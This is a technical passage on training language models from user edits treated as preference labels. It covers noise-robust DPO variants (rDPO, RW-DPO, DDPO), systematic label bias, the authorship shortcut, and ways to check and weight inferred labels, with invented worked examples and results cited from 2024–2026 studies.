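If a developer knows the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a method called rDPO. With $\ell(x,y_w,y_l)$ again standing for the DPO loss on one pair, its loss is

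$$\hat\ell_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(x,y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(x,y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

The second term is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. To see why subtracting it works, let $A$ be the DPO loss with the correct label and $B$ the loss with the wrong one. The data contain the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

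$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]A}{1-2\varepsilon} = A .$$

The terms with $B$ cancel, leaving the loss on clean data. In the earlier example, training had doubled the probability of Thursday and halved that of Tuesday. The DPO loss was 0.41 with the label for Thursday and would be 1.10 with the label reversed. At a flip rate of 20%, rDPO changes these losses to 0.17 and 1.33. The first occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average is again 0.41.

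An older remedy, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the loss for the reversed preference instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, but the average loss no longer equals the loss on correct labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the expected value of rDPO's outputs falls short of the best possible by an amount on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

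where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of pairs. The shortfall goes to zero as data accumulate, at the price of the same factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ in the number of pairs. The proof assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair, and that the starting model's outputs vary in every feature that matters. It also assumes a log-linear model, which roughly corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. In practice a developer would have to choose the flip rate by trial on held-out data.

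One experiment compared DPO, cDPO and rDPO on generating positive film reviews, using 10,000 training pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same score as DPO trained on clean labels.

Later tests gave less favorable results. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 general comparisons with some labels flipped at random. The table gives each method's win rate, as judged by a reward model, against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

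| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO performed worse as flips increased, even though the experimenters gave it the true flip rate, while the two newer methods did not get worse. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, gives each label a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A label with $w=1$ counts in full, one with $w=\tfrac12$ has no effect, and one with $w=0$ counts in reverse. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and repeats. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes every label with its reverse in proportions that depend on the model's ranking.

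A good win rate does not show that a method has found the wrong labels, though. With 30% of labels flipped, only 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, the share expected by chance, compared with 51% for RW-DPO. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage may come from something other than repairing flips.

### When the errors agree with each other

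Flipping 20% of labels at random has the same effect as replacing 40% of them with coin tosses. Labels from invalid edits are usually worse than coin tosses because their errors share a cause.

Suppose 30% of a company's edit-derived pairs come from task switches in which the person went on to write something longer. In the other 70%, users are indifferent to length, so the longer text wins half the time. Overall, the longer text wins in

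$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

of the pairs. The model learns a taste for length that no user has. By the formula for the ideal DPO model, with $\beta = 0.1$, it would multiply the odds of the longer text by about 490.

More data won't remove this error. With 100 pairs, the developer would estimate the longer text's share as 65%, give or take about 9 points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to 1 point, and the developer would become nearly certain of a preference that doesn't exist.

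Errors that all favor the same kind of text can reverse a real preference even when most labels are right. If 30% of pairs are invalid and all favor the longer text, and users chose the shorter text in 70% of the valid pairs, the longer text would still be labeled as preferred in $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 51\%$ of all pairs. Random flips cannot reverse a preference at any rate below 50%.

Luo and colleagues make the same distinction for models that compute value as a weighted sum of features, as coactive learning does. An error in the scale of the weights makes every preference look too weak or too strong, while an error in their direction gives features the wrong relative importance. With enough data and evenly spread features, random flips shrink the weights without changing their direction. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction, even when they affect a minority of pairs.

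In their simulations, the available corrections helped little. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO's learned weights pointed about 34 degrees away from the true ones, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. rDPO left the angle the same but had a smaller overall error because it corrected the scale. RW-DPO reduced the angle only to 32 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for training on the correct labels.

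RW-DPO is vulnerable because it uses the model to judge the labels. If the first round of training has biased the model towards long texts, it rates labels that wrongly favour long texts as reliable and correct labels for short ones as suspicious. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a method starting near such a wrong solution stays there.

Even a perfect model could not identify every flip from a single label. Suppose a developer knows the exact value gap $d$ between two options and thinks the label is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that the smallest possible chance of misjudging whether it is flipped is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. If the gap is 1, as it is between Thursday at 10 am and Tuesday at 3 pm, that chance is 27%. A label favoring Tuesday might be a recording error, or the user might have picked Tuesday that time.

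Other recent work lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) extends its results from uniform flips to flips that are more common in borderline cases. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that errors which affect one label more often than the other are equivalent to symmetric ones. This result is useful when a labeller tends to pick whichever answer comes first, because a developer can shuffle the order. Shuffling would not help with edit data, because the errors favour the person's text wherever it appears.

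*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) offers a method closer to what developers need for edits. It estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the pair's content and the relation between the two responses. For edits, a developer could also use facts from the log, such as how many minutes passed before the edit or whether the suggestion panel was open. These facts can indicate a task switch or an unseen suggestion without relying on what the model has already learned about good writing. Luo and colleagues point out, however, that the method is reliable only if its model of the flips is right.

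### Errors that grow as the assistant improves

The harm from unseen suggestions changes with the assistant, even if task switches stay equally common for years. In an invented example of 1,000 requests, 400 users never see the suggestion and write their own version. The other 600 read it and replace it only when their own version is better, though real readers sometimes make mistakes.

| How often the suggestion is better | Pairs from readers | Pairs from non-readers | Wrong labels | Flip rate |
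|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 400 | 80 | 9% |
| 50% | 300 | 400 | 200 | 29% |
| 80% | 120 | 400 | 320 | 62% |

As suggestions improve, the share of wrong labels rises for two reasons. Users who don't read the suggestions reject more that were better than their own version, and users who do read them accept more, which removes those suggestions from preference training. In this example, most labels are wrong once the suggestion is better in more than about 71% of requests. Further training would then push the assistant back towards what its users write without help.

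A flip rate measured at launch could therefore be badly wrong a year later, even if users' habits had not changed.

### Learning to recognise the human

In a pair derived from an edit, the chosen text is always the person's. A model can therefore reduce its loss by learning to recognize text that a person has worked on, without learning why anyone would prefer it. Typing errors, contractions or a missing greeting might be enough to identify that text. This *authorship shortcut* also reduces the loss on wrongly labeled pairs, because the person's text is marked as better there too.

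Corrections that assume a known flip rate push the model harder toward the shortcut. In ordinary DPO, the push to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected texts fades as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this push, which is one third at a flip rate of 20%. Their loss relies on similar pairs with opposing labels to balance this constant, but the system's text is never the preferred one in a pair derived from an edit.

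In the closest direct test, *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When they trained a reward model with human stories as the chosen texts and AI stories as the rejected ones, training converged quickly but accuracy stayed below 30%. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between human and AI writing, which let the model separate the two without learning what makes a story good. The benchmark includes human stories for only some of its prompts, so a model that had learned only to spot human writing would have no basis for choosing on the rest.

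To fix this, they removed the difference in authorship from some of the training pairs. Two language models continued the same story opening, but only one could see the human author's continuation, and that model's version became the chosen text. This produced about 10,000 pairs in which an AI had written both texts. Other pairs contrasted two human stories with different numbers of readers, or a human story with an AI rewrite that changed only a limited part, such as the ending. After training on about 100,000 pairs from all their methods, the best reward model reached 75.0%. The final dataset was also much more varied, so removing the authorship difference does not alone explain the improvement.

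The stories in that test were separate works, whereas an edited text still contains much of the AI's wording. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' revisions of them, always marking the revision as better. The best model agreed with 74% of 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets.

Some of those judgements compare human writing with AI writing, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested a commercial AI detector, which isn't designed to judge quality. It was almost perfect on some of these comparisons, but close to chance when the texts were both by humans or both by AI. A high score on human-AI comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a reward model measures quality.

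The paper's better evidence comes from comparing texts that were all written by AI. Nine experienced writers judged several AI revisions of a draft. They agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. The reward model must therefore have learned something besides how to spot a human author. The editors were professionals who had read each draft and were trying to improve it, which is the most favourable case for learning from edits.

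On the benchmark in *StoryAlign*, a reward model from this work scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing. The shortcut may explain the low score, but so may the model's training on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words rather than whole stories. Several reward models trained on ordinary comparisons scored lower.

None of these studies used edits by ordinary users. A developer who has such edits could check for the shortcut as the detector test did, by comparing accuracy on pairs from different kinds of author with accuracy on pairs from the same kind. Robot takeovers would need a different comparison, since a person's movements may be jerkier or slower than a robot's whether or not they are better.

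### Correcting systematic errors with a small trusted sample

Systematic errors can remain hidden however many edits are collected, but a small number of reliable labels can reveal them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for datasets in which an AI labels most of the pairs and people label a few.

In the length example, the longer text won 65% of 10,000 edit-derived pairs. Suppose the developer picks 500 of these pairs at random and asks the users which version they prefer. The longer text wins 65% according to the edits, but 50% according to the users' answers. The edits therefore overstate the preference for length by 15 points, and subtracting 15 points from the original 65% gives the correct 50%.

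The method, called debiased DPO (DDPO), does the same with the training loss. Let $\ell_i$ be the DPO loss on pair $i$ with its cheap label and $\ell_i^*$ the loss with its trusted label. For $N$ pairs with cheap labels and $n$ pairs with both kinds, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big(\ell_j - \ell^*_j\big).$$

The first part is ordinary DPO. The second estimates how much the untrusted labels distort it. The weights $w_j$ compensate for differences between the two sets of pairs. For example, if short emails make up half of the large set but only a quarter of the trusted one, each short email in the trusted set counts double. If the trusted set is a simple random sample of the large one, every weight is 1.

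Unlike rDPO, this method requires neither a flip rate nor a theory of what causes the errors. It can correct a bias toward length, Thursdays or human typing errors if the trusted sample is large enough to reveal that bias.

Xia, Xia and colleagues prove that the resulting model falls short of the best one by at most an amount on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right).$$

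Here $v$ measures how flexible the model is, $\nu$ is how often the cheap labels disagree with the trusted ones, and $\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. The constant $c$ is small if some kinds of text are rare in the trusted data. If the two kinds of label seldom disagree, a small trusted sample is enough.

When the edits and the trusted labels often disagree, the corrected estimate may be worse than one based on the trusted labels alone. In the length example, users have no preference, so their answers would match the edits only half the time. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 4.4 points for counting the 500 answers. If only 10% of the labels disagreed, the margin would be about 3 points, so using the edits would improve the estimate.

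To test DDPO, Xia, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the labels in three datasets, then restored the correct labels on a random 20% of the pairs. In a fourth test, a small language model supplied the less trusted labels and a larger one supplied the trusted labels. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates in percent, against the untrained model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

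| Task and source of errors | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, weaker AI labeller | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The paper is about bias, but random flips are the kind of error that least needs this method. The last row is more relevant, because a weak labeller can have consistent biases of its own. In that test, DDPO recovered about 60% of the performance lost to wrong labels, compared with about 92% for dialogue with random flips. This comparison is rough because different models judged the two tests. The main experiments also lack a model trained only on the trusted labels, so it is impossible to tell how much the cheap labels contributed.

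The paper's second method, DIPO, does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but it needs a labeller, such as an AI, that can judge new outputs throughout training. It therefore cannot be trained from a log of old edits alone.

### What has to change for edits

An AI labeller can compare any two texts, but edits label only the suggestions that someone changed. The trusted sample therefore has to come from a wider set of records than the edits. If a developer samples only edited suggestions, they can use the correction to find edits that made things worse, but not to learn about suggestions that users accepted. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that the sample never includes, such as those from users who ignore every request for feedback.

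The people who give the trusted labels also need the right information. An outside annotator comparing Tuesday at 3 pm with Thursday at 10 am doesn't know that the client cancelled Tuesday. The user knows, but the question has to ask which time they would have preferred if both had been possible. Otherwise the trusted label will repeat the error in the edit. The question should also allow the answer "no preference", since forcing a choice between "3 pm" and "15:00" would add random labels to a small sample, where they do the most harm.

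In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers usually preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

For edits, the correction depends on the margin $z_j = \beta\,[h(x_j,y'_j) - h(x_j,y_j)]$ by which the model favours the user's version in pair $j$. If the user confirms that their version is better, the two losses are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. If the user says the suggestion was better, the difference between the losses is $-z_j$, so the correction adds $w_j z_j / n$ to the total. Training then lowers the margin on such pairs and, if the model generalises, on similar pairs that nobody checked.

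A large language model might instead memorise the few reversed pairs. Because each one carries more weight than an ordinary edit, the model could keep lowering the loss by pushing their margins down, without learning anything about the other pairs. The theory avoids this by limiting the model's flexibility. In practice, the developer would need to keep some trusted labels out of training and stop training when the model does worse on them.

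The trusted sample also goes out of date as the assistant improves. A correction estimated with an old version would remove too little of the error from unseen suggestions, so each new version needs fresh answers from its users.

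## How can inferred labels be checked before training?

Asking users for trusted labels takes up their time, so it makes sense to begin with what the software can check by itself. A log that holds only the request, the suggestion and the final text allows a developer to compare the two texts, but not to test visibility or comparability. Those need more detail:

| What the log should hold | What it helps to test |
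|---|---|
| The exact text on screen, when it appeared and disappeared, and how far the user scrolled | Visibility |
| The request, the calendar and the messages the assistant could read, both when it made the suggestion and when the user acted | Comparability |
| Each successive version with its time, including changes the user undid | Comparability and meaningful difference |
| The name and version of the model that wrote the suggestion | Whether the pair is relevant to the model in training |

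Successive versions matter because a final text can combine edits made for different reasons. Suppose a user changes "3 pm" to "15:00" at 9:02. At 11:30, just after a message from the client, the user moves the call to Thursday. The first change is a comparison under the original facts, but the second may be a response to the message, and the final invitation doesn't separate them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, gave professional writers an editing tool that had an undo button and logged every change in order, so the researchers could follow the whole process.

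In PHIL, Jiang and colleagues kept the weights of the robot arm's model fixed while collecting corrections, so every rejected plan came from the same model. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks has to record which version made each suggestion instead.

A log this detailed contains private messages. A developer could record only that a message arrived, but then couldn't tell whether the message was related to the edit.

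### A log of 1,000 suggestions

Here is an invented log from an assistant that drafts emails and proposes times for calls. In this example, whenever the assistant failed to display a suggestion, the user wrote something different from it.

| What happened | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| The assistant never displayed the suggestion | 300 |
| The assistant displayed it and the user changed nothing | 420 |
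| The user edited it after switching tasks or learning something new | 60 |
| The user made only a trivial edit | 70 |
| The user made an edit that passes every check | 150 |

If a developer turns every difference into a pair, only 150 of the 580 pairs (26%) are usable. Some of the other 430 labels are correct, because some users would have rejected the suggestion if they had seen it, but the records aren't good evidence for those labels.

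Real logs do not sort themselves this neatly. The developer has to apply a rule for each group, and every rule makes mistakes in both directions:

| Rule for keeping a pair | A case it wrongly keeps | A case it wrongly drops |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant displayed the suggestion | The draft stayed on screen for a minute while the user was out of the room | The user read the draft in a phone notification, which the log does not cover |
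| The final text differs from the suggestion | The email program, not the user, changed the formatting | The user left the proposed slot in the calendar but rang the client to agree on another |
| No new message or task came before the edit | The client cancelled Tuesday by phone | A newsletter arrived just before the user moved the call |
| The edit changes more than two words | The user reordered a list of attendees for no particular reason | The user changed "we can" to "we can't" |

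A stricter rule for inferring labels usually excludes more false preferences but also misses more real ones. For example, a minimum time on screen excludes some unread drafts but also some quick rejections.

A language model can apply the rules that depend on meaning, though it will make mistakes. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used automatic checks to decide whether edits to scientific papers were valid. A model from a second company agreed with the main checker on 86.6% of 1,323 items. One of the researchers then examined 30 items that the main checker had accepted and the second model had rejected, and found 13 of them invalid. The checks passed 70.5% of paragraph edits, but only 102 of the 198 that removed a piece of evidence, because the checker rejected deletions that took out too much or left the paper incoherent. Even justified rejections can therefore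 leave fewer edits of one type than of another. Looking for disagreements between two models is an easy way to find suspicious cases, but the models may also agree on the same mistake, so someone should also read a random sample of the pairs that the rules kept and of those they dropped.

### Asking the same person again

The user who made the edit is the best authority on what they prefer. A few days later, the developer can show them both versions in random order, without saying which was theirs, and ask which they would rather have used. This tests the label more directly than any other check. But it is hard to keep the user from recognising their own writing, and people are not always consistent.

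*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal details from their past chats. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

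A developer needs to allow for this when reading the results. Suppose each answer matches the person's stable preference with probability $p$, independently of the other. Two answers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Now suppose users confirm 65% of a company's edit-derived pairs. If a share $v$ of the labels matches the users' stable preferences, then

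$$0.8\,v + 0.2\,(1-v) = 0.65,$$

so $v = 0.75$. Three-quarters of the labels are right, although users confirmed fewer than two-thirds. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the 68% is a rough figure, and a company would have to measure the consistency of its own users.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two checks that would also help with labels inferred from edits, although its raters judged how similar two texts were, not which they preferred. Raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, and gave exactly the same overall score on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases. The study also mixed in pairs of identical texts, which received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a study of edits, a rater who reports a strong preference between two identical emails is probably not reading them.

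It also helps to ask writers why they made a choice, as Röttger and colleagues did when a writer preferred one paragraph to the other. Someone could explain the same choice with "The client had cancelled" or "I like mornings", but the two reasons should lead to different training data.

A lighter option is to show people the preference the system has inferred. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a tool for making video clips that learns from users' edits and reversals. When a new task resembles an earlier one, the tool displays the relevant preferences and applies only those the user confirms. This can catch a bad generalisation before it does harm. But the user is judging a general rule after seeing the system's interpretation, so a confirmation is weaker evidence than a blind choice between two texts.

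### Asking independent judges

People who did not make an edit have no stake in it and can judge whether it improved the text by common standards. In the 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction. Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the AI's original, a writer's edit and an automatic edit by a language model. Three writers ranked each set of versions, which were unlabeled and in random order, and nobody judged a paragraph they had edited or seen before.

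The judges ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. These shares and the average ranks (1.5 for the edit and 2.5 for the original) imply that the edit ranked above the original in roughly 76% to 85% of judgements, whereas edit-derived pairs would label the edit as better in all of them. Some of the difference is taste, since the judges agreed only moderately (Kendall's W was 0.505, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings).

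This is good evidence for pairs from paid professionals who read every draft closely, but weaker evidence for any particular change within a text. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they changed averaged 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. It averaged only 0.23 when a match also required them to name the same fault. Most people may think a writer's edit improved a paragraph even though other writers would have left half of the changed phrases alone.

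Outside judges are of little use for checking labels inferred from edits to a calendar invitation, because they don't know the user's schedule and there is hardly any shared standard for good call times.

### When the judge lacks the user's information

Chat users rarely edit an answer they dislike. Instead, they reply with a message like "Could you label the y-axis?", and a developer can infer that they rejected the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how well this inference works in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat.

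In one study, researchers labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand. Two of them labelled the same set of about 54 conversations and agreed well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement fell to 0.60 when they also had to pick among six detailed categories. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

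They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method, KTO, used the original answers, each marked as good or bad according to the user's reaction. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the models to imitate. The table gives the results for WildChat on two benchmarks, both scored by GPT-4, with higher scores being better. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests.

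| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

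Answers that took the complaint into account gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst scores of the three kinds of new answer on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

The judge may also be part of the problem. In a separate comparison on LMSYS, a reward model chose between a new answer that used the complaint and one that did not. It picked the first 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when also given the complaint, even though the answers were the same. A judge that isn't given the user's later request may mark down an answer for meeting it.

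Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this bias makes feedback look less useful than it is. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the complaint. It chose that revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

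An AI also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, but on real conversations it agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the test on answers they had deliberately damaged, so that the fault was known. Agreement with humans was much better there (0.81), but in 45% of the larger model's cases the AI still chose the other revision over the correct one or called a tie. The researchers did not train models on the feedback, so their results don't show that it would have improved the scores in the table.

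AI judges can fail even when they need no private information. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with expert judges on only 37.8% of pairs from the corpus of professional edits, which is worse than chance. A developer who used GPT-4o to check those edits would have thrown out many of the good ones.

### Withholding suggestions at random

Withholding a random share of suggestions, described earlier as a test for attention, can also measure how much the suggestions influence people. The assistant has to log the suggestions it withholds.

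Suppose a scheduling assistant logs a suggested slot in 1,000 cases but withholds it from the user in 200 of them. Users book the logged slot in 10% of those 200 cases and in 45% of the 800 cases where the assistant displayed it. Displaying the slot therefore changed at least 35% of decisions, give or take about 5 points. Anyone whose decision changed must have considered the suggestion, so at most about 65% of users can have ignored it. The true share may be far lower, because the test doesn't count people who considered the slot and turned it down. It also can't identify which edits came from people who never looked at the suggestion.

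The cases where the suggestion was withheld also show what people write unaided, so independent judges can compare those texts with edited drafts from similar requests. If the edited drafts are much closer to the assistant's style than the unaided texts are, people are probably keeping features they would not have chosen themselves.

A developer can also randomise what the assistant proposes. In an earlier example, an indifferent user moved one call in ten, but the records held 90 moves to Thursday and 10 to Tuesday because the assistant had proposed Tuesday nine times as often. If it proposes each day 500 times, the records will hold about 50 moves in each direction and the false preference will disappear. The same experiment would measure how often people make an edit and how often they make the reverse edit. Misra and colleagues' balance equation depends on the ratio of those two rates.

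### Predicting choices that were left out of training

If labels reflect stable preferences, a model trained on some of them should predict others. The developer should test the model on blind choices by people whose edits were not in the training data. Testing on more edits would not work, because a model could predict those from the authorship shortcut alone.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran part of this test on the reward models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, using experts' blind rankings of paragraphs that were not in the training data. The best model overall agreed with the experts on 72.6% of pairs from the corpus of professional edits, on which GPT-4o had scored 37.8%. But these experts were among the writers who had edited the corpus, so the model may have learned their particular tastes. In the separate test with nine writers, the model agreed with individual experts more often when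 its scores for two texts were further apart. An expert preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

A prediction score means little without an estimate of how consistent people are. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences by participants it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6% for an untrained AI judge. Participants agreed with themselves 73.9% of the time on strong preferences. The earlier formula implies that each answer matched a stable preference about 85% of the time, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 85%.

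Good predictions show that the labels contain a pattern, but the pattern may not be a preference. For example, a model could predict the user's next edit perfectly by learning that one client always cancels Tuesdays.

### Who is left after filtering

The 150 pairs that pass every check are more reliable than the other 430, but they come disproportionately from people who read suggestions carefully and make substantial changes, and other people may want different things.

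Suppose careful users send 300 of the 1,000 requests and hurried users send 700, but careful users supply 120 of the 150 usable pairs. Careful users choose the more detailed email in 80% of their pairs, and hurried users in 30%. In the filtered data, the detailed email wins 70% of the time. If each group's share of the pairs matched its share of the requests, it would win 45% of the time. The assistant would learn to write long emails for people who mostly want short ones, even though each label is correct.

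The developer can correct this by giving each hurried user's pair a weight of 3.5 and each careful user's pair a weight of 0.375, which restores the 45%. The weighted estimate would be only as precise as one from about 59 equally weighted pairs, because 30 pairs now represent 700 requests. The weighting also assumes that hurried users want the same things when they stop to edit as when they don't.

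Real feedback is also unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues found that in LMSYS, requests that drew positive or negative feedback were slightly less well written than random ones. Requests that drew praise were also slightly more toxic, partly because some users thanked the model for answering questions it should have refused. A developer who kept only the clearest praise would give those users more weight than most.

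Filtering for strong preferences has a similar drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 pairs with a clear preference out of 821 judgements, because people were inconsistent about the rest. The 72.8% accuracy therefore applies to easy cases, while an assistant may face mostly close ones.

### Dropping doubtful pairs or giving them less weight

A developer can give a doubtful pair less weight instead of discarding it. If errors are independent and preferences are fairly even, a label that is right with probability $p$ should get a weight proportional to $2p-1$, and it carries about $(2p-1)^2$ times as much information as a perfect label.

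In the invented log, the 60 edits that followed a task switch or new information have doubtful labels. If 95% of the 150 good labels are right, those 150 pairs are equivalent to about 122 perfectly labeled ones. If 60% of the doubtful labels are right, the 60 doubtful pairs add the equivalent of only 2.4 more, which hardly justifies including them. If 80% are right, they add about 22, and dropping them wastes useful data.

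When errors share a cause, giving the doubtful labels a low weight reduces the error without removing it. Suppose users favour neither day, but cancellations moved all 60 calls from Tuesday to Thursday, and the 150 good pairs concern the same two days and split evenly. If every pair counts equally, Thursday wins 64% of the time. If the developer believes that 60% of the doubtful labels are right and gives them a weight of 0.2, Thursday still wins 54%. Dropping them gives the correct 50%. Dropping is therefore safer when the developer knows what went wrong and can identify the affected pairs.

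Weighting makes more sense when quality varies from case to case for no single reason. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats people's takeovers as a mixture of good and bad corrections, because such a complex body is hard to control even for someone who knows what the robot should do. Edit size is a weak basis for the weights, although the log already contains it. In the 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers tended to change more in drafts they had rated lower, but the correlation was weak ($r = -0.31$) and accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Blind answers from a sample of users in each group of pairs give a better estimate, though 100 answers still leave a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

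Another common check is whether users repeat an edit. *Promptile* lowers the priority of a prompt fragment when users often reject or remove it in similar situations, so a single odd edit has little effect. But repeated edits are not always separate evidence, because they can share one cause, as when a user moves five Tuesday calls because of the same standing meeting.
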